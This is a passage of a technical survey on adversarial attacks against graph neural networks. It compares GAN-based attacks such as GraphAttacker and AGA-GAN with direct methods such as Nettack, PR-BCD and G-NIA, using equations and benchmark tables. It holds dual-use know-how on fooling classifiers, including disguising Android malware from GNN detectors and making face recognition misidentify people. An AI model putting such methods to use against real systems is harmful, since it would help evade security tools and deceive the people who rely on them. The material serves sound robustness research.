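Some methods get more examples from one graph. CANA treats each node's neighbourhood as an example, although neighbourhoods overlap and so are not independent. NetGAN, described in the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), learns to generate random walks, which are paths that move from node to linked node, so it never has to generate a whole graph at once.

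Whether examples are scarce also depends on the task. In graph classification, each input is a separate graph, just as each input to an image classifier is a separate image. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense*, represent each Android app as a graph of the functions it calls. They drew 15,848 apps from one of their datasets, so a GAN for this task has plenty of real examples.

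Nodes in one graph also affect one another. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* points out that graph models benefit from this, because they classify a node partly by its relationships. Suppose an attacker links two documents that each have four other neighbours, none of them shared. In a two-layer network that takes plain averages, the new link can change the predictions for both documents and their eight neighbours. In a standard GCN, the effect reaches one link further because the new link also changes the weights of existing links.

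A change to a graph that helps an attack on one node can help or hinder an attack on another, unlike a change to one image in a set. This matters most when attacking many nodes at once. An attacker interested in a single node can ignore the effect on its neighbours, unless the extra errors would reveal the attack.

### Too many possible links

An image generator outputs one number for each color channel of each pixel, which is 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. A graph with $N$ nodes has $N(N-1)/2$ possible links, which is about 3.7 million for Cora and 194 million for PubMed. Dai and colleagues also tested a graph of financial transactions with 2.4 million nodes, which has about 2.8 trillion possible links. Doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the output a generator would need, whereas an image generator's output grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

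Chen, Zhang and Lin (2020), in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Graph Embedding via GAN*, attribute the slowness of GAN attacks on graphs to the time and storage needed to generate a full-size graph. The output is also mostly zeros. In Cora, only 0.15% of possible links exist, so a generator that produced no links would be right about more than 99.8% of node pairs.

Finding the best changes is harder still. There are about $5 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose five of Cora's possible links. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) calls the problem essentially NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But an attack only has to find changes that fool the victim, even if they aren't the best ones.

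Adding fake nodes makes the problem smaller, because the attacker chooses only the new nodes' links. The 68 fake nodes that Greedy-GAN added to Cora had about 186,000 possible links, one-twentieth as many as in the whole graph.

Graphs also vary in size, and their nodes have no natural order, unlike the pixels of an image. Renumbering the nodes can change the adjacency matrix without changing the graph. MalGAN, an earlier GAN for disguising malware, takes a fixed-length list of features, so it doesn't fit graphs. Yumlembam and colleagues rebuilt it as VGAE-MalGAN, whose generator is a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph and reconstructs its links.

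### Ways to produce whole links

The simplest remedy for rounding is to train the generator on unrounded scores and apply a threshold at the end. A GCN can compute with a link weight of 0.3, so the gradients exist. But the attack may work only on the fractional graph. If ten candidate links with scores of 0.3 together change the target's label, a threshold of 0.5 deletes all ten and the attack fails. GAFNC avoids this by applying its threshold during training, which makes its gradients approximate.

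Gumbel-softmax sampling adds random noise, so that small changes in a score matter. For a yes-or-no choice with score $p$, the standard version computes

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + g\right)/\tau}}$$

where $g$ is random noise and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close $s$ comes to 0 or 1. With a score of 0.45 and noise of 0.5, $s$ is 0.57 at a temperature of 1 and 0.95 at a temperature of 0.1. Both values round to 1, so this draw adds the link. Over many draws, a score of 0.45 adds the link 45% of the time and a score of 0.10 adds it 10% of the time. The rounding problem doesn't disappear entirely, because the gradient describes a graph with 0.57 of a link while the victim receives a whole one. A lower temperature narrows that gap but leaves most draws with almost no gradient.

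*Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the sampling helps. Its attack, GA2C, uses a version of the sampling to choose the features of fake nodes. With three fake nodes per target, GA2C lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.5% to 57.1%. Picking the highest-scoring features instead lowered it only to 69.5%, so sampling accounted for about half of the damage. Sampling made less difference on Citeseer (3.3 points) and PubMed (5.5 points).

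Greedy-GAN avoids fractional links by choosing changes greedily according to the gradient. GradArgmax, an attack by Dai and colleagues, uses the same method to add and delete links between existing nodes. It has to consider every pair of nodes, so it can't handle large graphs without further approximation.

Chen and Zhou (2024) point out in *AGSOA* that greedy attacks also tend to get stuck on choices that look good only at first. Suppose link A cuts the true class's lead by 0.3, while links B and C each cut it by 0.2 alone but by 0.8 together. With a budget of two links, a greedy attack takes A first. If A doesn't interact with the others, the attack cuts the lead by only 0.5 in total and misses the better pair.

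Reinforcement learning needs no gradient through the graph, because it tries whole changes. RL-S2V, another attack by Dai and colleagues, changes links one at a time, then gets a reward of 1 if the victim model is wrong and −1 if it is right. It picks one end of each link and then the other, so on Cora it scores about 5,400 options per link instead of 3.7 million. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* still uses reinforcement learning for the same reason, treating the choice of features and links as a series of decisions.

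The method needs many trials, and each decision depends on the one before. Ju and colleagues name the lack of parallel computation as the main limitation of their attack. The attack's success also depends on the choice of reward. GA2C normally receives a reward for any increase in the victim's loss. When Ju and colleagues based the reward on accuracy instead, the GCN kept 71.3% accuracy on Cora rather than 57.1%, because changes that didn't immediately flip a label received no reward.

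Dai and colleagues compared greedy choice with reinforcement learning on two tasks. In node classification, each attack could delete one link near the target. In graph classification, the victim had to count the separate pieces of small artificial graphs. The table shows the accuracy that the victims kept:

| Task | No attack | Random changes | Greedy gradient | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
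| Nodes, Cora | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| Nodes, Citeseer | 71.6% | 67.6% | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| Graphs, two-layer victim | 93.2% | 78.7% | 69.5% | 42.9% |
| Graphs, four-layer victim | 98.9% | 95.1% | 95.8% | 70.2% |

On Cora, trying every permitted deletion lowered accuracy only to 70.7%, so both methods were close to the best possible result. When only one change is allowed, a greedy attack can't miss a better pair of changes. The greedy attack did much worse on whole graphs, and against the four-layer victim it was no better than random changes. Dai and colleagues suggest that the gradients of different links become similar because the victim's final step combines all the nodes into one summary. Greedy choice is therefore a fix that takes little computation for node classification, but it is unreliable for whole graphs.

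### How GraphAttacker rebuilds the GAN

GraphAttacker developed from AGA-GAN, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020. Both have a generator and two discriminators. The similarity discriminator is trained to distinguish the altered graph from the original, and the attack discriminator is a classifier that the generator is trained to fool.

AGA-GAN's generator is a two-layer GCN followed by a step that scores every pair of nodes in each direction. Suppose the link from node $i$ to node $j$ scores −0.4 and the link from $j$ to $i$ scores 0.8. The generator averages the two scores to 0.2 and applies a sigmoid function, which gives 0.55. Because this is above the threshold of 0.5, the generator links the two nodes. The generator can change links, features or both.

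The attack discriminator is a GCN too. It serves as a surrogate for the victim. Training alternates between four steps:

1. The similarity discriminator learns to tell the original graph from the altered one.
2. The generator learns to fool the similarity discriminator.
3. The attack discriminator learns to classify the nodes of the original graph correctly.
4. The generator learns to make the attack discriminator misclassify the target.

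In the last step, the generator's loss is $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the attack discriminator's probability for the target's true class. The loss falls from 2.30 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1. AGA-GAN applies its losses in turn instead of adding them as AdvGAN does, so an update that makes the graph more similar to the original can partly undo the update that fooled the classifier.

To save time and memory, the attack alters a subgraph around the target and then puts it back into the full graph. A subgraph of 100 nodes has only 4,950 possible links. Chen and colleagues normally included nodes up to three links away, because smaller subgraphs contained less than 2% of Cora or Citeseer. They also added random nodes from other classes, equal to 20% of the subgraph, since nearly all of a target's neighbours may belong to one class.

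AGA-GAN sizes its networks to fit each target's subgraph, so the attacker loses AdvGAN's speed on new inputs. A generator trained for a 100-node subgraph can't produce one with 80. The similarity discriminator also has only one real example, the target's original subgraph, so it learns whether a graph matches that original, whereas CANA's discriminator learns what real neighbourhoods look like in general.

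None of AGA-GAN's losses counts the changed links. GraphAttacker checks the perturbation budget, including a limit on node similarity, after generating a graph. This check can reject a graph with too many changes, but unlike AdvGAN's hinge loss, it doesn't train the generator to keep perturbations small.

The rebuilt GAN, AGA-GAN, works. With up to 20 changed links, it fooled a GCN on 98.6% of 140 targets in Cora, compared with 92.9% for Nettack. It changed 6.6 links on average, which is more than the four a typical document has. An attack counted as a success if any of 20 attempts on the target worked, so the success rate for a single attempt is probably lower.

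### The test of an ordinary GAN

The most direct evidence that an image-style GAN fails on graphs comes from GraphAttacker, in which Chen and colleagues tested an unmodified GAN. Its success rate stayed below 10% even when it changed a very large number of links.

One would expect this from a GAN without an attack loss, which doesn't produce adversarial examples on images either. If the GAN trains on only one graph, its ideal output is that same graph, so the victim's predictions don't change.

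The difficulty of attacking graphs does not alone explain this low score, because a crude attack called DICE did better in the 2020 tests. It reached 55.0% against a GCN on Cora by changing 20 links. DICE randomly deletes some of the target's links and adds links to random nodes of other classes. It has no generator and does nothing to make its changes realistic, but those changes push the target towards a wrong label, and nothing in the unmodified GAN did that.

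AdvGAN's attack loss would push the generator toward examples that the target model misclassifies. The test therefore shows that training for realism alone does not produce an attack, but not that AdvGAN's full objective would fail on graphs.

GraphAttacker's success doesn't show that an image-style GAN must be rebuilt for graphs, because it adds an attack loss, a subgraph and a new way of producing links all at once. A fairer test would train a generator of link scores with AdvGAN's three losses, adding only a threshold to turn scores into links, and then introduce GraphAttacker's other changes one at a time. The hinge loss would probably have to count changed links, because its usual norm is a poor measure of how many changes remain after thresholding.

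### Close relatives of AdvGAN on graphs

No published study appears to have run that test. AGA-GAN comes closest, since its generator has to fool both a classifier and a similarity discriminator, as AdvGAN's does. It keeps most of AdvGAN's objective but changes how the generator produces its output. GAFNC also combines an attack loss with a discriminator. The objective itself is therefore unlikely to be what fails on graphs.

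Other systems use parts of AdvGAN's objective. VGAE-MalGAN trains its generator against a substitute for the malware detector, and it lowered the detection rate of GNN classifiers. It only adds nodes and links, so that the malware's original functions stay in place, rather than using a discriminator for realism.

*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a generator to raise a GNN's loss with perturbations of limited size. This resembles AdvGAN without its discriminator, but the purpose is to make the GNN more robust. *AdvSynGNN* (2026) also trains a GNN on generated perturbations, which it adds to the adjacency matrix. A link with a weight of 0.4 can be useful in this kind of training, but an attacker can't add a fraction of a citation to a real graph.

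GANs can also produce whole graphs for purposes other than making a classifier err. *GIN-Graph* (2025) uses a generator that outputs continuous link and feature matrices, with a GCN as the discriminator, to explain what a GNN has learned. *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (2026) uses a GAN that generates a full matrix of link scores to reconstruct data.

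In *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019) attacked a graph convolutional network that recognises actions, such as throwing, from the movement of a person's joints. The joints are the nodes and the bones are the links. Their attack, CIASA, shifts the joints' coordinates and leaves the links alone. Most of the obstacles to using an image-style GAN on graphs are missing here, because the coordinates can change by small amounts like pixel values, the datasets contain many separate recordings, and the number of joints is fixed.

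CIASA moves a skeleton's joints in small steps to make the classifier predict a chosen wrong label. It limits each shift, preserves bone lengths and uses a GAN to help keep the skeletons looking human. Liu and colleagues report high success rates, which suggests that discrete links are a bigger obstacle than graph convolution. But CIASA computes each perturbation step by step, as PGD does, so it doesn't show whether a trained generator could do the same in a single pass.

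## The view that graph attacks do not need a GAN

Many attacks on GNNs succeed without a discriminator. Some compute the changes for each target directly, by search, gradients or a formula. Others train a generator, but only to fool the victim model while keeping its changes within limits. Their developers mostly compare these attacks with one another and make no claim about GANs, so the view that graph attacks do not need a GAN is an inference from their results. The results support it well on success rates, where direct attacks match or nearly match GraphAttacker, but less well on realism, because few of these attacks have been tested for it.

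### Nettack scores every possible change

Nettack, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, changes links and features to make a GNN misclassify one target node. It first trains a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function $\sigma$. The weights of the two layers then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores for all nodes are

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W$$

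where $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with the GCN's weighting, and squaring it spreads features across two links.

For every permitted change, Nettack computes the target's highest wrong-class score minus its true-class score. It makes the change that gives the largest result, then repeats until it has used up the budget. Suppose the true class leads by 0.9. Adding one link would cut the lead to 0.3, deleting another would cut it to 0.5, and adding a word would cut it to 0.7. Nettack adds the link, then scores the permitted changes again on the new graph.

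Nettack calculates the effect of adding a whole link, whereas a gradient describes the effect of adding a tiny fraction of one. The two can differ even for a plain average. If a target and its one neighbour both have the value 1, the gradient for linking a node of value −1 predicts that the average will fall from 1 to 0. It actually falls to 0.33, because the new link also increases the number of values in the average. In tests on real graphs, some gradients had the wrong sign. Nettack avoids the slow work of recomputing the whole graph for each score by using a formula to update the relevant entries of $\hat{A}^2$ one by one.

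The budget is the target's number of links plus two, or about six changes for a typical paper in Cora. Two further rules keep the changes inconspicuous, which is also the purpose of a discriminator, but the rules need no training. A change to the links must barely change the distribution of link counts, and a new word must be one that often appears alongside the node's existing words. In neural-network papers, the words that Nettack changed most often included "bayesian" and "inference" with these rules, and "david" and "averages" without them.

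The main tests were poisoning attacks, so the GCN trained on the altered graph. The table shows the share of targets it still classified correctly:

| Graph | No attack | Random links | FGSM | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, a version of Cora | 90% | 61% | 3% | 1% |
| Citeseer | 88% | 60% | 7% | 2% |
| Political blogs | 93% | 36% | 41% | 6% |

Exact scoring was only slightly better than FGSM on the citation graphs but much better on the blogs, where FGSM did worse than random links. Nettack was much weaker when it could change only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, leaving 67% of the Cora-ML targets correctly classified.

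### Attacks on graphs with millions of nodes

An attack on a whole graph has to choose among all possible links, and the standard gradient method stores a number for each one. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) estimate that this takes about 20 GB of memory even for PubMed. A generator that outputs a full adjacency matrix has the same problem.

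Their attack, PR-BCD, keeps only a random sample of the possible link changes in memory and gives each a probability. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the GNN with each change applied in proportion to its probability.
2. Use the gradient to raise the probabilities of changes that increase the GNN's loss.
3. Lower the probabilities if they add up to more than the budget.
4. Drop at least half of the sample, starting with the least promising changes, and draw new ones.

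After a while the attack stops drawing new changes and refines the ones it has. It then picks whole links at random according to their probabilities. Its memory use depends on the sample size, so it no longer grows with the square of the number of nodes.

Geisler and colleagues also found that a better loss could double an attack's strength. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps rising as the probability of the true class falls, even after a node is misclassified, so an attack can waste its budget on nodes that are already wrong. They replaced it with the hyperbolic tangent of the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. This loss has a slope of 0.99 when a node's true class leads by 0.1, but 0.01 when it leads by 3, so the budget goes to nodes that are close to changing class. AdvGAN doesn't have this problem on images, because each image has its own budget.

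On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links pushed a GNN's accuracy below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores links. A version of the attack for single targets worked on a graph of 111 million papers, more than 600 times the size of CANA's largest, with less than 11 GB of memory. It succeeded about 90% of the time when the number of changes was limited to a quarter of the target's links.

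PR-BCD was slightly stronger than Nettack on Cora-ML. The same study compared it with SGA, a gradient attack that works on a subgraph around the target. These are the success rates against a trained GCN on Cora-ML, with the same budget for both attacks:

| Budget, as a share of the target's links | PR-BCD | SGA |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 38% | 36% |
| 50% | 65% | 51% |
| 100% | 96% | 82% |

PR-BCD used the victim's own gradients, while SGA used those of a simpler surrogate, so some of the gap reflects better access.

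### The strongest attacks of 2025 and 2026

Recent direct attacks have moved away from gradients. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) argue that treating links as fractions leads to solutions far from the best one. Their attack uses an evolutionary search over whole link changes and needs only the victim model's outputs. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack. *PEANUT* also avoids gradients. It uses the GNN's final representations of existing nodes to determine how to connect fake ones.

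For features, the search can be replaced by a formula. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* introduces SepAttack, which scores a change to word $i$ on node $u$ as

$$s_{ui} = [\hat{A}^2]_{tu} \, (W_{ic'} - W_{ic})$$

where $t$ is the target, $c$ its true class and $c'$ the class ranked second. The first factor measures how strongly node $u$ influences the target. The second measures how much the word favours the wrong class over the true one. SepAttack changes the words with the best scores. With five changes to the target's own words, it compared with two older attacks as follows:

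| Attack | Success, Cora | Success, Citeseer | Time per Cora target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 23.0% | 19.5% | 0.005 s |
| Nettack | 19.5% | 10.5% | 0.352 s |
| IG-Attack | 13.0% | 6.0% | 154 s |

Nettack's feature step uses the same formula, so SepAttack's higher success may come from having no rule against unusual words rather than from a better way of choosing words. All three rates are low, so changing a few words is much less effective than changing a few links, which SepAttack doesn't do.

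### A generator with a random code

Direct attacks start again for every target. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton, in *Graph Attacks with Latent Variable Noise Modeling*, instead trained a generator, GALVN, that changes node features and has no discriminator. It works in three steps:

1. The encoder, a GCN, turns a node into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of 50 numbers.
2. GALVN draws a latent code $z = \mu + \sigma \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise.
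3. The decoder, a small ordinary network, turns the code into a perturbation $\delta$, which GALVN adds to the node's features.

To attack a node through its neighbours, GALVN adds the perturbation only to their features. For a node with true class $y$, the loss is in effect

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(s_y - \max_{k \neq y} s_k, \, 0\big) + \lambda \|\delta\|_2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

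where $s_k$ is the victim's score for class $k$. The first term reaches zero once the victim is wrong, and the second penalises large changes. The published formula has a minus sign before the second term, which would reward large changes if taken literally, so the sign is probably a slip.

The last term compares the code's distribution with standard random noise and keeps the code from becoming predictable. For a single number with a mean of 0, the term is 0 when the standard deviation is 1 and rises to 1.81 when the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1. A code with almost no variation would give nearly the same perturbation every time. AdvGAN has no random code, so it always produces the same perturbation for a given image.

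### One framework on images, text and graphs

The longer paper by Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, applies the same design to three kinds of data. The encoder and decoder suit the data in each case, while the loss stays the same. The victims were a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs, a recurrent network for film reviews from IMDB and a GCN for Cora and Citeseer. The table shows success rates on inputs the generator trained on:

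| Data | Generator with random code | Generator without it | Best direct attack listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| IMDB reviews | 71% | 44% | 36% |
| Cora | 88% | 100% | 99% |
| Citeseer | 81% | 100% | 99% |

Bose and colleagues tested one attack design on both images and graphs, which is rare. It did at least as well on graphs as on images once the random code was removed, so training a generator can carry over to graphs without a discriminator. They present the results as a demonstration of flexibility and say that a full comparison would need more benchmarks.

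The graph result is easier to achieve than it looks, because the generator could change word features by fractions. It could add 0.3 of a word to a paper, which a real attacker can't do. The graph version never rounds its output, so it avoids the main obstacle that discrete data poses for a generator. That obstacle mattered in the text experiments, where the generator fooled the victim model on 9% of the reviews when it rounded its output to real words only after training, and on 71% when it approximated the rounding during training.

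The comparison with Nettack is also unreliable. When attacks could change only the neighbours' features, the generator succeeded on 62% of Cora targets and 54% of Citeseer targets, compared with 33% and 38% for Nettack. But those Nettack figures, and its 99% on Cora in the table, match the results in Nettack's own paper and appear to come from there. In that paper's tests, Nettack could also change links, had a strict budget and attacked a GCN that trained on the altered graph. The generator attacked an already trained GCN and had only a penalty on the size of its changes. In the SepAttack tests, where Nettack could change five of a target's words and no links, it succeeded on only 19.5% of Cora targets.

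### G-NIA makes one fake node in one pass

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) provides a better test of a generator against direct optimisation. Each attack could add only one fake node with one link. OPTI, the direct attack, optimises the fake node separately for each target, while G-NIA uses a trained generator.

G-NIA first generates the fake node's features from the target's true class, the wrong class to which the surrogate gives the highest probability, and a summary of the target. A second network then scores the target and its neighbours as places to attach the fake node, and G-NIA links the node to the one with the highest score. This network also takes the fake node's features as input, because the best link depends on what the node will pass along it. Removing that input cut the success rate on Reddit from 99.9% to 62%.

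Both steps use a version of Gumbel-softmax sampling to choose whole links and words. The only loss is the attack loss, which CANA also uses. Realism comes from fixed limits, such as keeping feature values within the range found in the graph.

| Graph | No attack | OPTI | G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Amazon products | 21.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 87.0% | 85.6% |

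G-NIA caused almost as many errors in a GCN as OPTI did. It took 0.0025 seconds per Reddit target, compared with 1.17 seconds for OPTI, and attacked all the test nodes in 5 seconds instead of 2,333. These times exclude training, so G-NIA saves time overall only if its training takes less than about 39 minutes or the attacker has many more targets.

The speed comes from training a generator, and a discriminator did not contribute to it. Some direct attacks are also fast, which reduces the advantage. AFGSM, which uses an approximate formula to build fake nodes, took 0.027 seconds per target in the same test, although it was less successful. SepAttack takes about 0.005 seconds, but on a different task and machine.

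### GraphAttacker against direct attacks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GraphAttacker*, compare their GAN with several direct attacks on a GCN. One of these is IG-JSMA, which averages gradients over a gradual change from no link to a full link, so that they better predict the effect of a whole one. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of changed links:

| Graph | GraphAttacker | IG-JSMA | SGA | Nettack |
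|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.4%, 6.1 | 97.6%, 4.8 | 94.7%, 5.6 | 91.0%, 6.1 |
| Citeseer | 98.5%, 5.7 | 97.2%, 3.9 | 92.8%, 4.2 | 86.0%, 6.9 |
| PubMed | 98.6%, 6.4 | 98.3%, 5.2 | 95.4%, 4.5 | 82.1%, 8.1 |
| Political blogs | 90.0%, 8.6 | 89.1%, 6.4 | 86.7%, 6.9 | 83.0%, 11.9 |

GraphAttacker has the highest success rate on every graph, but its lead over IG-JSMA is at most 1.4 points, and IG-JSMA always changes fewer links. On Cora, the lead is about one target out of 140. The reported margins of error overlap on all four graphs.

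The test conditions also favoured GraphAttacker. It had 20 tries at each target, so a success rate of 19% per try would be enough to reach 98.4% if the tries were independent and all targets equally hard. Its budget was 5% of the links in the graph, or about 271 changes for a single target in Cora, whereas Nettack's usual budget would allow about six for a typical target. GraphAttacker made 6.1 changes on average, but it was allowed far more on any one target.

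Some of the baseline figures came from the papers that introduced those attacks, and those papers may have used different targets or data splits. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the choice of training and test nodes can change how GNNs rank, and proposes a stricter procedure to avoid overestimating attacks. A one-point lead across separate experiments is too small to rank GraphAttacker above IG-JSMA.

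The comparison is fairer when GraphAttacker is held to the same limit on link counts as Nettack. Its success rate on Cora then drops to 92.4%, with 5.5 changed links. This is still slightly better than Nettack, and GraphAttacker keeps its lead on the other three graphs. According to Chen and colleagues, SGA also meets this limit. SGA did better than the limited GraphAttacker on Cora and the political blogs, but worse on Citeseer and PubMed. The GAN is therefore competitive with direct attacks under matching limits, but not clearly stronger.

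JANUS, which beat its rivals at an equal budget, is better evidence for GANs, though TIRBA later did about as well without a discriminator.

### Speed, diversity and realism

A GAN might still be worth using even if other attacks succeed equally often, because it might produce changes faster, or produce changes that are more varied or look more realistic.

G-NIA provides the clearest measurement of speed, and it has no discriminator. A discriminator is used only during training, so adding one should not slow the finished generator. GraphAttacker gains little from having a fast finished generator because it trains on each target separately. The GraphAttacker paper reports how training time grows with the size of the subgraph, but gives no times for the rival attacks.

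Diversity matters because an attacker can try again after a failure, and a defender can train on a wider range of examples. Bose and colleagues tested its value by giving GALVN up to 100 new random codes for each failed target. When GALVN changed only neighbours' features, this reportedly improved results by 47% on Cora and 8% on Citeseer. The Cora figure must be a share of the failures, since adding 47 points to the original 62% success rate would exceed 100%. On that reading, success rose to about 80% on Cora and 58% on Citeseer. New codes can therefore succeed where earlier ones failed, but the test doesn't measure how different the perturbations are. The GraphAttacker paper gives diversity as a main reason for using a GAN, yet its four main measures cover only success and the size of the changes.

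Realism is the benefit most closely tied to a discriminator. The G-NIA paper plotted four of the method's fake nodes among real ones and found that they blended in, but left tests against detectors to later work. The same researchers then added a discriminator in CANA and tested it against detectors. GraphAttacker was less successful under stricter limits. On Cora, its success rate fell from 98.4% to 92.4% with the limit on link counts, and to 78.3% when the target also had to stay similar to its neighbours. On the political blogs, it fell from 90.0% to 51.3% with both limits.

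GraphAttacker's discriminator does not enforce these limits, and a direct attack could check them too, as Nettack does for link counts. But unlike a discriminator, these checks catch only the signs of an attack that someone thought to list.

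## Whether the discriminator makes an attack stronger

The evidence that a discriminator raises an attack's success rate is mixed. AdvGAN became weaker on MNIST without one, but a similar attack on face recognition did not. On graphs, adding a discriminator to a greedy search made little consistent difference. JANUS lost much of its strength without the part that contains the discriminator, but that part also contains the latent codes, so the loss may have another cause.

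### Removing the discriminator from image attacks

Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN on MNIST with three different losses, each time letting pixels change by at most 0.3:

| Losses used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Attack, GAN and hinge (AdvGAN) | 98.3% |
| Attack and hinge | 91.1% |
| Attack and plain norm | 86.2% |

The first two versions differ in the GAN loss, which seems to raise the attack's success rate by 7.2 percentage points, reducing failures from 8.9% to 1.7%. The plain norm lowers success further because it penalises every change, while the hinge loss ignores changes within its bound. Comparing AdvGAN only with the plain-norm version would make the discriminator's contribution look like 12.1 points, although about 5 of those come from the hinge loss.

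This is the best-controlled test of removing the discriminator on images, but it may also have changed the weight on the hinge loss. The full loss multiplies the hinge by $\beta$, while the published formula for the reduced loss has no weight, so the two versions weight the hinge differently unless $\beta$ was 1. Xiao and colleagues also report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the rates vary between training runs.

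A second test that removed the discriminator gave a different result. In *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, Merrigan and Smeaton (2021) used AdvGAN++, a variant whose generator starts from the victim model's internal features instead of the image. Their victim, Facenet, turns a face into 128 numbers, and they tried to alter each face so that its numbers moved towards those of the actor Nicolas Cage. They also tested the altered faces on VGGFace, a model the attack had no access to.

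| Version | Facenet | VGGFace | Facenet, after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| With discriminator | 98% | 99% | 87% |
| Without discriminator | 98% | 97% | 59% |

The paper's text gives 96% instead of 98% for the first result, but the discriminator makes little difference either way. The limit on pixel changes mattered far more. With the discriminator, tightening that limit from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced success on Facenet from 98% to 65%. Removing the discriminator shortened each round of training from 20 minutes to 15 and made training more stable.

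Merrigan and Smeaton found that their discriminator's output was about 0.5 for every image, altered or not. They concluded that it had not learned to detect altered images and so could not have trained the generator to make them hard to detect. But an output of 0.5 is also expected when the generator has succeeded and the two kinds of image have become indistinguishable, so their conclusion does not follow. Training a new discriminator on the finished images would help tell these cases apart.

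The blurring test suggests that the discriminator had an effect. Blurring removes fine detail, so training with a discriminator may have produced coarser changes that survive it. But the table compares only one trained model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap.

*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) argues that image attacks are better without a discriminator, because fooling a discriminator does not guarantee fooling a person and training two networks against each other is unstable. On CIFAR-10, the paper's generator reduced the accuracy of five classifiers to between 4.1% and 19.8%, compared with 19.1% to 52.7% for AdvGAN.

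On Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, AdvGAN had no effect on three of the five classifiers. The image-quality scores show that it had barely changed the pictures. A generator that changes almost nothing keeps both the discriminator's part of the loss and the hinge loss low, so training can produce one if the attack loss has too little weight. Adding a discriminator carries this risk, but better loss weights might have avoided the problem here.

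Lu and colleagues changed much more than the discriminator, so their comparison does not measure what a discriminator contributes. Their generator also learns which parts of a picture to alter, and it attacks the classifier's internal features instead of its output. AdvGAN still did better on one Imagenette classifier, reducing its accuracy to 10.8%, while their method reduced it to 19.2%.

### Greedy search with and without a discriminator

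Wang and colleagues ran their fake-node search both without a discriminator (Greedy) and with one (Greedy-GAN). Each cell below gives the Greedy result followed by the Greedy-GAN result. A stronger attack gives lower numbers in the accuracy rows and higher numbers in the last row, where the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label.

| Test | Cora, plain average | Cora, standard GCN | Citeseer, plain average | Citeseer, standard GCN |
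|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 100 targets | 0.08, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.09 | 0.03, 0.07 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| Accuracy, 100 targets, retrained GCN | 0.06, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.11 | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.08, 0.03 |
| Accuracy, all test nodes | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.07 | 0.16, 0.17 |
| Success, chosen label, 100 targets | 0.69, 0.76 | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.68, 0.65 |

Greedy-GAN did better in six of the 16 comparisons, worse in nine and equally well in one. With 100 targets, a difference of 0.03 is only three nodes, so most of these gaps mean little. The attack on all test nodes covers about 1,900 documents in Cora and 2,300 in Citeseer, which makes it much less sensitive to the choice of targets. Greedy-GAN never did better in that attack, and on Cora with the standard GCN it left accuracy 10 points higher.

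As published, Greedy can only add links and words to the fake nodes, while Greedy-GAN can also remove them. Being able to undo a bad choice could help the search, so some of Greedy-GAN's six wins may not be due to its discriminator.

Varying the discriminator's weight $c$ avoids this problem, because every run uses Greedy-GAN's own rules. At $c = 0.001$, the smallest value tested, the discriminator has almost no influence. If it strengthened the attack, accuracy should fall as $c$ rises from there. Accuracy on Cora stayed between 0.04 and 0.08 up to $c = 10$, so moderate weights weaken the attack little, if at all, but there is no sign that the discriminator strengthens it.

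### More similarity training in GraphAttacker

GraphAttacker has a similarity discriminator, which compares the altered graph with the original, and an attack discriminator, which stands in for the victim model. Chen and colleagues varied how many training steps each one gets per round. When they first stopped training the attack discriminator and gave the similarity discriminator more steps, both the attack's success rate and the number of changed links fell.

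This is expected if the similarity discriminator limits the size of the changes. With the attack discriminator's steps turned off, nothing trains the generator to cause a wrong label. Any success therefore comes from incidental damage to the graph, and fewer changes do less damage.

They then kept the similarity discriminator at 10 steps and increased the number of steps for the attack discriminator, which raised the success rate. With both at 10 steps, the attack worked well and changed fewer than 10 links on average. Going beyond 10 steps raised the success rate only slightly on the political blogs, while the number of changed links rose sharply.

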